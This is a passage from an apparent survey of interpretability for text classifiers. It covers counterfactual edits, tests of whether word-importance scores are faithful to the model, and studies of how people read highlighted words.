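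One MiCE edit changed the rating at the end of an enthusiastic film review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the label became negative even though the praise remained. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 small edits and found that MiCE changed ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier had apparently learned a shortcut, relying on the rating when there was one.

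Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review, and that its edits aren't strictly minimal, so part of an edit might have been enough to change the label.

Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates writing the edits from explaining the classifier. It is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can ask for a type of change, such as a negation, or mark the place to edit with a blank. The user runs the classifier only afterwards, on the edited sentences, and picks out the interesting ones. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the edits, depending on the dataset, were likely written by native speakers.

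As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, this makes it questionable how well the edits explain any particular model. An edit that changes the label still shows how the classifier behaves on that input, but Polyjuice may never propose the edit that exposes a strange shortcut the classifier uses. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice must be trained on example counterfactuals, which many classification tasks lack.

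The easiest method now is to ask a separate large language model for a small edit that would change the label, then run the classifier on the edited text. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) use such a prompt in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, but have the same model edit and classify. They point out that SHAP and LIME would need 100 to 1,000 calls to a large model for each decision. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), prompted GPT models produced more varied edits than Polyjuice did.

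Wang and colleagues found that the quality of counterfactuals produced by prompting fell quickly as texts got longer, with some cut short or reduced to summaries, though newer models may well do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still criticises unconstrained edits by language models as often irrelevant or unlike natural data, and uses real examples from existing datasets instead. A language model asked to make a review negative will probably make the changes a person would, such as replacing "good" with "bad". If the classifier depends on something odd, those edits may be valid without revealing that dependence.

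The published figures come from different classifiers and texts, so it is hard to say which method is best. Wang and colleagues also warn that many methods discard their failures before the results are measured, which makes the methods look better than they are. Keeping edits small tends to make fewer of them valid. Kalyvas and colleagues saw the same trade-off when models edited texts to change the labels they had assigned. Telling a model to identify the key words first produced smaller edits but changed fewer labels.

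### Changing only a name or a demographic term

Counterfactuals are at their best when the edit should make no difference, as with the name on a covering letter.

These edits take some care because swapping one word can make the rest of the text inconsistent. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses Polyjuice to test an approach that blanks out the words referring to a group and has a model fill the gaps. A program then filters and ranks the candidates.

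For *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions from a US medical exam dataset.

They asked each question once without demographic details and then with each of six openings that combined two sexes with three racial or ethnic groups, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer differed from the plain version's in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Even the most consistent model, MedGemma 27B, changed 16.0% of its answers.

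This doesn't show that race or sex caused a fifth of the answers, because the comparison was with a question that had no such opening, and adding any sentence might have changed some answers. The program also gave the patient's age as 45 when the original question didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a stress test. Comparing "Black male" with "White male", with everything else the same, would isolate race better.

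Some changes to the input should alter the answer. In another of the study's examples, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg correctly doubles the dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Sex can matter to a diagnosis too, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which changes in the answer are faults.

If swapping a term changes the label, the decision depended on that term, but an unchanged label shows much less. If replacing "gay" lowered a comment's score from 0.80 to 0.72, a site that removes comments scoring above 0.7 would remove both versions, and reporting only the label would hide the effect. Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistics over individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

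### Choosing among valid edits

Suppose an employer's classifier scores a covering letter at 0.45, and the threshold for an interview is 0.5. Mentioning a driving licence would raise the score to 0.55, and so would changing the applicant's name from Shaniqua to Stephanie. If the employer tells her only about the licence, the explanation is valid, minimal and useful, but it hides what may be unlawful discrimination.

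An authority that tested this explanation by running the edited letter through the model would find nothing wrong with it. Such a test can catch a false counterfactual, but it can't show whether a true one leaves out other factors that affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

This can happen even when the employer is honest. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a method which favours features people can easily change tends to leave out those they can't, such as race.

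 I​t may even persuade applicants that the result was within their control.

US credit law instead requires a lender that turns someone down to give its principal reasons, usually no more than four, without leaving any out. Official guidance suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with average applicants, so they can include things she could never change. They are also often vague. For example, "length of employment" doesn't tell her whether hers was too short or too long. But if she wants to challenge the decision, these reasons are closer to what she needs than a counterfactual, which is better suited to applying again.

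### Edits that change the meaning, and edits that don't

When a classifier is right, a valid counterfactual edit usually has to change the meaning of the text. For example, a hateful comment should be allowed only if it stops being hateful. This weakens one objection to counterfactuals for text, which is that they change what the writer meant, as "I am a tall man" does.

The opposite problem occurs when an edit changes the label but not the meaning. Wu and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Given a first sentence that described a woman holding a baby by a window, the model judged that "This woman isn't looking out the window" contradicted it, but that "This woman is not looking out the window" didn't. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the model should have given them the same label.

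The single edit exposed a real inconsistency in one case, but it could wrongly suggest to a developer that the model generally handles "n't" and "not" differently. When Wu and colleagues added negations to a sample of 895 examples, the two forms changed the label about equally often, around 43% of the time. Replacing a word like "the" with "no" changed it 92.8% of the time.

A rewording that keeps the substance is good advice for someone whose friendly message contains a swear word, but it also gives someone who wants to harass people a way around the filter. Ross and colleagues warn that people could misuse MiCE in this way. When a post really does break a site's rules, the site has a reasonable case for withholding counterfactuals, and the rule itself is a better explanation.

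### What a person can change

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals rest on easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change in the input corresponds to something a person can do. With text, the change can be much easier to make than the action it represents. An applicant can add "five years' experience" to a covering letter in seconds, but may need five years to make it true.

Changing one factor can also change another. A borrower who takes a better-paid job to raise her income resets her length of employment to zero, and may be rejected for that reason. If the lender never mentioned length of employment, she had no way of knowing to protect it.

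How hard a change is varies from person to person, but methods usually estimate this from the training data. A method might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in a job when it uses one lender's data, and $10,000 when it uses another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for that applicant. She may also have good reasons not to act on the explanation, such as needing to change jobs to get health insurance.

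The model may not behave as she expects either. It might score people higher if they have spent two to four years in a job than if they have stayed longer, so she could stay too long. An explanation of how to get a loan may also only describe how to get one at a high interest rate. By the time she has made the change, the lender may have retrained the model. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues think the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model has changed. That would make the advice reliable, but companies would probably become much more cautious about giving it.

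### Showing more than one edit

The usual reply to these objections is to show several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues find them by starting the search from different random points. People can then choose the change that suits them, and no single edit has to represent the whole decision. This works for the toy models, because listing every deletion that changes the label distinguishes model A from model B.

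Showing a user several different counterfactuals works less well on a long text, where nobody can list every possible edit. Researchers often measure diversity as the average distance between the edits, so a set can look varied without including the edit that matters most. For example, an applicant could receive five suggestions about her skills and not learn that a different name would have changed the decision.

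An interactive tool would let her test the name herself. Barocas and colleagues see promise in such tools but expect companies to resist them, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have already used counterfactuals to build accurate copies of models efficiently. A sensible compromise would give applicants a few varied edits and let an auditor test any edit. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want companies to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the recipient's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

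Wu and colleagues propose showing influence scores together with a few edits whose effects contradict them. In one example, a model was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, but replacing it with "woman" in one question changed the label. "In depression" had a high score, but changing it to "suicidal" did not change the label.

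Wu and colleagues tested such edits on 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. The students saw the SHAP scores and tried their own edits, mostly to the words with the highest scores. They then predicted the model's output for edits that the researchers' program had selected because they contradicted the scores, and were wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing. Because the edits were selected this way, the figure doesn't show how often scores mislead people in general. But the results do suggest that people who explore a model on their own tend to edit high-scoring words and miss the edits that would surprise them.

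## Testing whether an explanation matches the model's decision process

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, but they object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation leaves out something that matters for some inputs, so researchers can find a counterexample to any method. Several papers had already done so for attention and gradients, and Jacovi and Goldberg saw little use in more such papers.

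They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a film review classifier but not for a model that answers questions. They leave open how to measure how faithful a method is, and every test that researchers use relies on assumptions.

### Why human rationales are the wrong standard

Some datasets include human rationales, the words that people marked as their reasons for choosing a label. Comparing an explanation's highlighted words with these is easy, but it measures how plausible the explanation seems to people, not whether it matches the model's decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people knew how the model reached its output, they wouldn't need an explanation, so their markings can't be used to judge whether one is correct. Human rationales also support the correct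 label, while an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong.

Lyu and colleagues imagine asking people which words they would rely on and presenting their answer as the explanation. That explanation would match the human rationales perfectly, whatever the model did. The highlight on "gay" in "I am a gay man" would fail the same test even if it correctly showed what the model relied on.

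### Removing the highlighted words

A better test changes the text and runs the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, proposed two measures of this kind:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top words)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(top words only)

Here *f* is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the full text. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should lower this probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should preserve the probability, so a low sufficiency score is good. For long texts, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

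The Shapley values of the two toy models are identical, and "not" is the top word in both. The test results are very different:

| Top word: "not" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 |
| Sufficiency | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05 |

The explanation scores better on comprehensiveness for model A and better on sufficiency for model B, mostly because the models differ in how strongly they react to losing a word. If the explanation had wrongly put "bad" first, comprehensiveness would have been 0.3 for model A and −0.05 for model B. Putting "not" first instead raises comprehensiveness by 0.3 in both models. A raw score of 0.6 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for another choice of words.

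Both measures also depend only on the order of the scores. The leave-one-out and Shapley methods differ on whether "bad" counted for or against model A's label, but both rank "not" first, so they get the same test results.

DeYoung and colleagues included random scores for comparison. These are their results for film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
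|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched human rationales best on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. A developer who judged methods by how well they matched human rationales would usually have picked attention, even though removing the words it ranked highest affected the model less than removing those LIME ranked highest.

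LIME has an advantage in these tests because it also calculates its scores by deleting words. Lyu and colleagues call this the most fundamental problem with such tests, which in effect treat one explanation method as the truth and measure how closely the others match it. The tests also assume that words contribute independently, so a highlight that correctly marks one of two insults gets a comprehensiveness score of zero if either insult alone is enough to produce the classifier's output.

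Deletion and insertion curves extend the same idea. For a deletion curve, a program removes words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring word, and plots the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds the words in the same order. Model A's deletion curve falls from 0.7 to 0.1, then rises to 0.5 because the model's output is higher for an empty review than for the word "bad" alone. Steps like this last one count toward the result but reveal little about the original text.

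### Random weights and planted shortcuts

Two other tests check an explanation method without measuring how the output changes when words are removed. In the first, which Lyu and colleagues credit to Adebayo and others (2018), a developer replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. The model now behaves differently, so its explanations should change too. The test can rule out a method that always highlights emotional words, for example. But passing it is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a method that highlights words at random would also pass.

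The second test plants a shortcut in the data, an idea that Lyu and colleagues say two groups of researchers independently adapted from work on images. The researchers assign random labels to a set of reviews, so that nothing in the text predicts the label. They then change every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Any model that does better than chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation method should highlight them.

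This is one of the few tests with a known right answer, but the answer is known only for a model trained on altered data. One of the two groups found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task. If so, a method that finds the planted articles may still fail on a site's own toxicity classifier. A one-word shortcut is also about the easiest thing for a word score to show. Model A's treatment of "not bad" is harder to show because the effect comes from the two words together.

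### Texts the model never saw

The main objection to deletion tests, which also applies to scoring words by deletion, is that the model's training data didn't include such broken texts. The output may change because the deleted words were important evidence, or only because the sentence is broken.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Yet a new classifier trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

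The figures may not apply to text, where neighbouring words repeat each other less than neighbouring pixels do. But Lyu and colleagues think the problem is more serious for text, because deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless, while deleting a pixel hardly changes a picture.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual version of this objection is too weak. For a single trained model, the output clearly fell because someone removed the words. What would have happened if the model had been trained on such texts is a question about a different model.

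One objection to word influence scores is that people wrongly expect them to reflect what the model learned from its training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on single words and then scores each word by replacing it with a mask, a special token that stands for a hidden word. The classifier never saw a mask in training, so its output for a mask depends largely on its random starting weights and on settings the developer chose. Each word's score is a comparison with that arbitrary output, so retraining the classifier from a different random start could change all the scores.

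How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A commenter will never post a text full of gaps, so the model's outputs for such texts are useful to them only if they help predict its outputs for edits a person might make.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained a new model from scratch and measured its accuracy. If the scores identify useful information, accuracy should fall further than it does after removing random pixels. On three large sets of photographs, the basic methods they tried, including gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random. The clear exceptions were two methods that combine many noisy estimates. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive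 Information* (2021) also found Integrated Gradients weak on this test, as accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs but creates two others. First, the test examines a new model instead of the one whose decision the user wants explained. Second, inputs often contain the same information twice. If a review calls a film both "terrible" and "awful", a new model can learn to rely on "awful" once "terrible" is removed. Accuracy then stays high, which makes an explanation look wrong even if it correctly showed that the original model relied on "terrible".

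For text, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, reduced the second problem by repeatedly masking some of the highest-scoring words, retraining the model and recalculating the scores, so "awful" should be masked in a later round. They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets with two types of model. A method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, which contradicted earlier findings on images and on attention.

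### Training the model on text with gaps

A developer can avoid retraining for every test by training the model from the start on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but most of its words removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but the models handled shortened texts much better.

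Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do something similar with RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. Such models are pretrained on text with usually only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, and they may lose the ability to handle masks when a developer later trains them to classify. Madsen and colleagues leave half of the texts in each training batch whole and mask a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in each of the others.

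The researchers then check that masked text is familiar to the model, using a statistical test that compares the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for other masked texts from the same source. Finally, they mask the words with the highest scores, recalculate the scores for the rest, and repeat until every word is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if the model performs worse than it does when random words are masked.

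In a comparison of nine scoring methods on 16 datasets, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. Training the model on masked text makes both these methods' scores and the test more meaningful. The results also apply to the model in use if the developer deploys the one trained this way. A site that buys its toxicity scores from another company can't retrain the classifier, so it needs a test that works on the model as it is.

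### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, rather than using a fixed cut-off between important and unimportant words. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in about eight out of ten versions of the text. These tests therefore use the whole range of scores and don't always delete the same words.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this approach. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. On long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while the common gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores came second out of eight on the original sufficiency measure, with 0.132, where higher is better. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.138, but it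 kept 62 words. None of the other methods scored above 0.089.

To correct this, Huang and Chan adjust each method's scores until they keep the same share of words, *π*. They raise every score to the power *α* and choose *α* so that

(*s*₁^*α* + *s*₂^*α* + … + *sₘ*^*α*) / *m* = *π*

where *m* is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the words on average. With *α* = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70%. The order stays the same, and the test can now compare methods at any chosen *π*.

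Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Random scores now had the worst average sufficiency on both models, as they should. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other.

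The advantage over random scores also depended on how many words the test kept. On short film reviews, most methods did better than random on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the result casts doubt on highlights, which usually mark far fewer words.

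### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make random words the centre of the test. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the output survives:

retention = (output for the kept words − output for an empty text) / (output for the full text − output for an empty text)

They repeat this with 50 random sets, each with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of those sets that the explanation beats. A useless explanation should score about 50%.

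In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. The explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the output to 0.72. Retention, the share of the original rise above 0.50 that remains, is therefore 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The explanation beats 46 of the 50 random word sets, a win rate of 92%. The second method replaces the other words with words from other texts in the dataset, avoiding any that point to a label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the output falls to 0.61. Retention is now 0.39 and the win rate 68%, although the model and the explanation haven't changed.

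Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had win rates below 50%, which they describe as worse than random. That label is harsh for the nine that were between 45% and 50%. Fourteen of the 18 came from gradients, which often gave their highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

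Switching between deletion and replacement sometimes changed the win rate greatly. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 percentage points. In 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, switching methods moved the win rate across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the start of positive evidence.

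They recommend reporting both results and trusting an explanation more when the two agree. That is sensible, but agreement doesn't fully answer the objection about unfamiliar texts. The text "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", so both tests could be wrong in the same direction.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test with ERASER's measures, this time on steps in the written reasoning of ten larger models. The results differed on 53 of 120 combinations, and in 49 of those only ERASER's result was positive. Removing almost anything from the reasoning damaged the output, so random steps scored nearly as well as the chosen ones. However, Basu and Chakraborty chose the raw score of 0.5 that counted as a pass, and DeYoung and colleagues had published scores for random selections beside their own. The result is mainly a reason not to rely on raw scores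 alone.

The final test was whether win rates followed agreement with human rationales. In three models, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a correlation of 0.14 or more. This is direct evidence that a convincing highlight is no more likely to be faithful than an unconvincing one.

### Building attribution into training

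The most ambitious response is to design the model around its explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose details Guide Labs released in August. The model learns by restoring masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. Using a mask to represent a missing word therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. Its influence scores measure how much masking each token changes the output.

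The Guide Labs team defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated margin. Validity means the model's training covered that kind of change, which turns the objection about unfamiliar texts into a requirement that a developer can meet in advance.

Steerling-8B also has a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts just before its output. The raw score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so a developer can remove a concept's contribution and know how the score will change. The labels may still mislead. In the Steerling team's example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, so a reader would misunderstand what its contribution represented even though the number was correct.

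The design seems to reduce performance, though it is hard to say by how much. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the team's experiments with models of different sizes, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction was no greater in larger models.

Training a model on masked text doesn't solve the problem of interactions between words. If model A had been trained this way and still gave the same outputs, its leave-one-out scores would meet the validity condition and exactly match the effect of removing either word alone. But the scores would add up to 0.9, while removing both words lowers the output by only 0.2. The team says that its guarantee covers specific questions about the model and doesn't make the whole computation understandable.

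### No method wins everywhere

None of these studies found a method that performs best across models, languages and tests. Methods that remove words tend to do well when the test also removes words, as LIME did on ERASER, but even this advantage isn't reliable. Hase and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and several others with a simple random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the best one. They gave every method the same amount of compute. The only method that consistently beat random search was one they had designed to search directly for sets of words that score well on the test, so its good results are to be expected.

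Basu and Chakraborty's results show that a method's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another. With deletion, gradients had the study's highest win rate, 97.2%, for a Llama 3.1 model on the sentence-pair task. The same method had a win rate of 46.0% for the same model on short film reviews.

The results changed just as much between languages. In tests on French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, win rates for attention ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. Some of this variation came from the datasets. GPT-2's win rate in German was 52.4% on texts originally written in German, but 34.1% on English film reviews translated into German. A company can't assume that an explanation method tested on English comments will work on German ones, even with the same classifier.

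A developer can test the method on the classifier, language and kind of text that the site will use, with random words for comparison. This applies Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree. It takes more work than citing a published ranking, but the published rankings don't agree.

### Predicting behaviour and describing the computation

Calling an explanation faithful can mean that it predicts how the model will respond to edits or that it describes the computation inside the model. The tests above mainly check the first claim.

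Checking the order of the words is a fairly weak test, even of that claim. A stricter test would add the scores of the remaining words to the output for an empty review and check how well the sum predicts the output for each shortened text. The Shapley values for toy model B pass this test, but those for toy model A give predictions that are off by 0.35 for both "not" alone and "bad" alone. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that predictions from scores can fail badly for whole classes of methods.

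None of this settles the second claim. Model A could be a program that looks up its four outputs in a table, or one that calculates them with the formula 0.5 − 0.1*n* − 0.4*b* + 0.7*nb*. Every deletion test would give the same result for both programs, although they work differently. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with sorting algorithms, which can put any list in the same order by different steps. They therefore reject the common assumption that two models with identical outputs must have the same reasoning process.

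A commenter who wants to edit a post usually needs only the first claim to be true. A developer who wants to repair the classifier may need the second, because correcting a table entry takes different work from correcting a formula.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether features that score as influential on a classifier also affect GPT-2's own predictions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small neural classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these features, then scored each feature's influence on the classifier with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. Finally, they strengthened the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful"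 over "awful" as the next word.

The three methods largely agreed with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effects. This suggests that agreement between methods is not good evidence that the scores are right, though some developers treat it that way.

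Xie and Al-Moubayed also made two kinds of edits, 100 of each, and tested whether the scores could identify the internal features that had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it scored 0.520, close to chance, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions. They suspect the reason is that a deletion slightly changes many features at once.

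The study covers one small, old model, one layer and one task, and many of its correlations were too weak to be statistically reliable. The scores also explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own behaviour, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two systems rather than from error in SHAP. But developers who study a model's internals often train a second classifier to read them. The scores may describe that classifier well and still be a poor guide to how the model itself uses the same features.

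## What people understand from highlighted words and whether it helps them

Highlights can describe a model accurately without helping the person who sees them. A commenter might misread the colours, or read them correctly but not know what the classifier would do with a different comment. A moderator might predict the classifier well and still make worse decisions with its help. Researchers mostly test these outcomes separately, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which explanations had different effects on people's predictions of a model's behaviour and on the decisions they made with its help.

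### Misreading the colours

In highlighted text, a stronger colour means that a word mattered more to the model. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read highlights that way. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short reviews with the words in various shades of red, and rated how important they thought one word in each review was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so the 7,500 ratings should have depended only on the shade.

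Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but several unrelated things also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise probably comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word, while the fall is harder to explain. Words in long sentences got lower ratings than equally red words in short ones, and ratings rose gradually during the experiment. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings. People seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they themselves would have relied on.

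Some of this may be scepticism rather than misreading. One participant understood the colour of a red full stop but didn't believe it, and rated the full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Scepticism can't explain the effect of word length, though, which appeared again when 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task and when 60 people saw real Integrated Gradients scores.

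Both problems make it harder to find a classifier's faults from its highlights. A classifier that depends on something odd, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example, will produce highlights that look odd, and readers may discount them even though they reveal the fault.

A word's colour also affects how important its neighbours seem. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, based on ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model. With random scores, a strong colour on "New" in "New York" could make "York" seem more important too. But when neighbouring words didn't form a phrase, a strongly coloured word made the next one seem less important.

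With SHAP scores, the word to the right now had an effect within phrases, raising or lowering the rating depending on how strongly coloured the rated word was. A designer therefore can't rely on a single correction. Jacovi and colleagues present their results as proof that neighbouring words can mislead people in a common setting, and don't assume that the same effects occur elsewhere, though their experiments did reproduce the effect of word length.

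Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. The first drew a bar for each word in a separate area, giving long and short words the same space, which removed the effect of word length. The second adjusted the colours to cancel out the errors that a statistical model predicted. This removed the upward drift in ratings over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other effects remained with both remedies. Bars look like the better choice for a website, because a drift over 150 sentences hardly matters to someone who sees one explanation.

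### Mistaking what a highlight means

A person can read every shade correctly and still misunderstand why the words are marked. Schuff and colleagues describe a later paper in which Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlights can be either a summary, which contains everything needed for the decision, or evidence, which influenced the decision but was not enough for it.

Suppose a site highlights only "not" in the phrase "not bad" because that word has the highest score in both toy models. The highlight is correct as evidence for both models, since removing "not" changes either model's label to negative. It is correct as a summary only for model B, which gives "not" alone a 0.75 probability of being positive, while model A gives it 0.4 and labels it negative. The highlight looks the same for both models, so the site has to explain in words what it means.

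Readers may also not see why a highlighted word counted the way it did. In Amazon reviews, "problems" is evidence of a positive review, because people write "no more problems". "Fit" is evidence of a negative one, because buyers expect a product to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) asked 300 people whether puzzling words like these were evidence of a positive or a negative review. Those who got no help were right half the time, no better than chance.

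Participants who saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word gave more correct answers, as expected, since the chart nearly shows the answer. But they didn't find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no help did, and they struggled to describe how a reviewer might use the word. Examples made describing its use easier, especially short phrases such as "worth the money" and "waste of money". People did best with the chart and examples or phrases together, though no combination made them more confident.

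Much of the confusion comes from scoring words one at a time. A highlight on the whole phrase "no more problems" would probably not confuse readers. If a developer does show single words, software could pick out the ones that need explaining. Qu and colleagues asked a language model which sentiment each of 600 words would suggest, and its estimates correlated with people's answers at 0.91.

### Can people predict the model?

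Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new or edited inputs after seeing explanations. It matters to a commenter who wants their next comment to be accepted, and to a developer who wants to know where a classifier will fail. In a forward simulation test, people predict the output for a new text. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see a text with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version.

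Tests that ask people to predict a model's output are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation can include the predicted probability, so people who see one for a test text can read the answer from it. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by giving the correct label and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by giving no explanations for the test inputs and including as many wrong outputs as right ones.

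In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. Across both types of test, 32 students gave more than 2,100 answers about film reviews and census records. For the census records, the model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. Before seeing explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on records. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

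| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly always fixes the output) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
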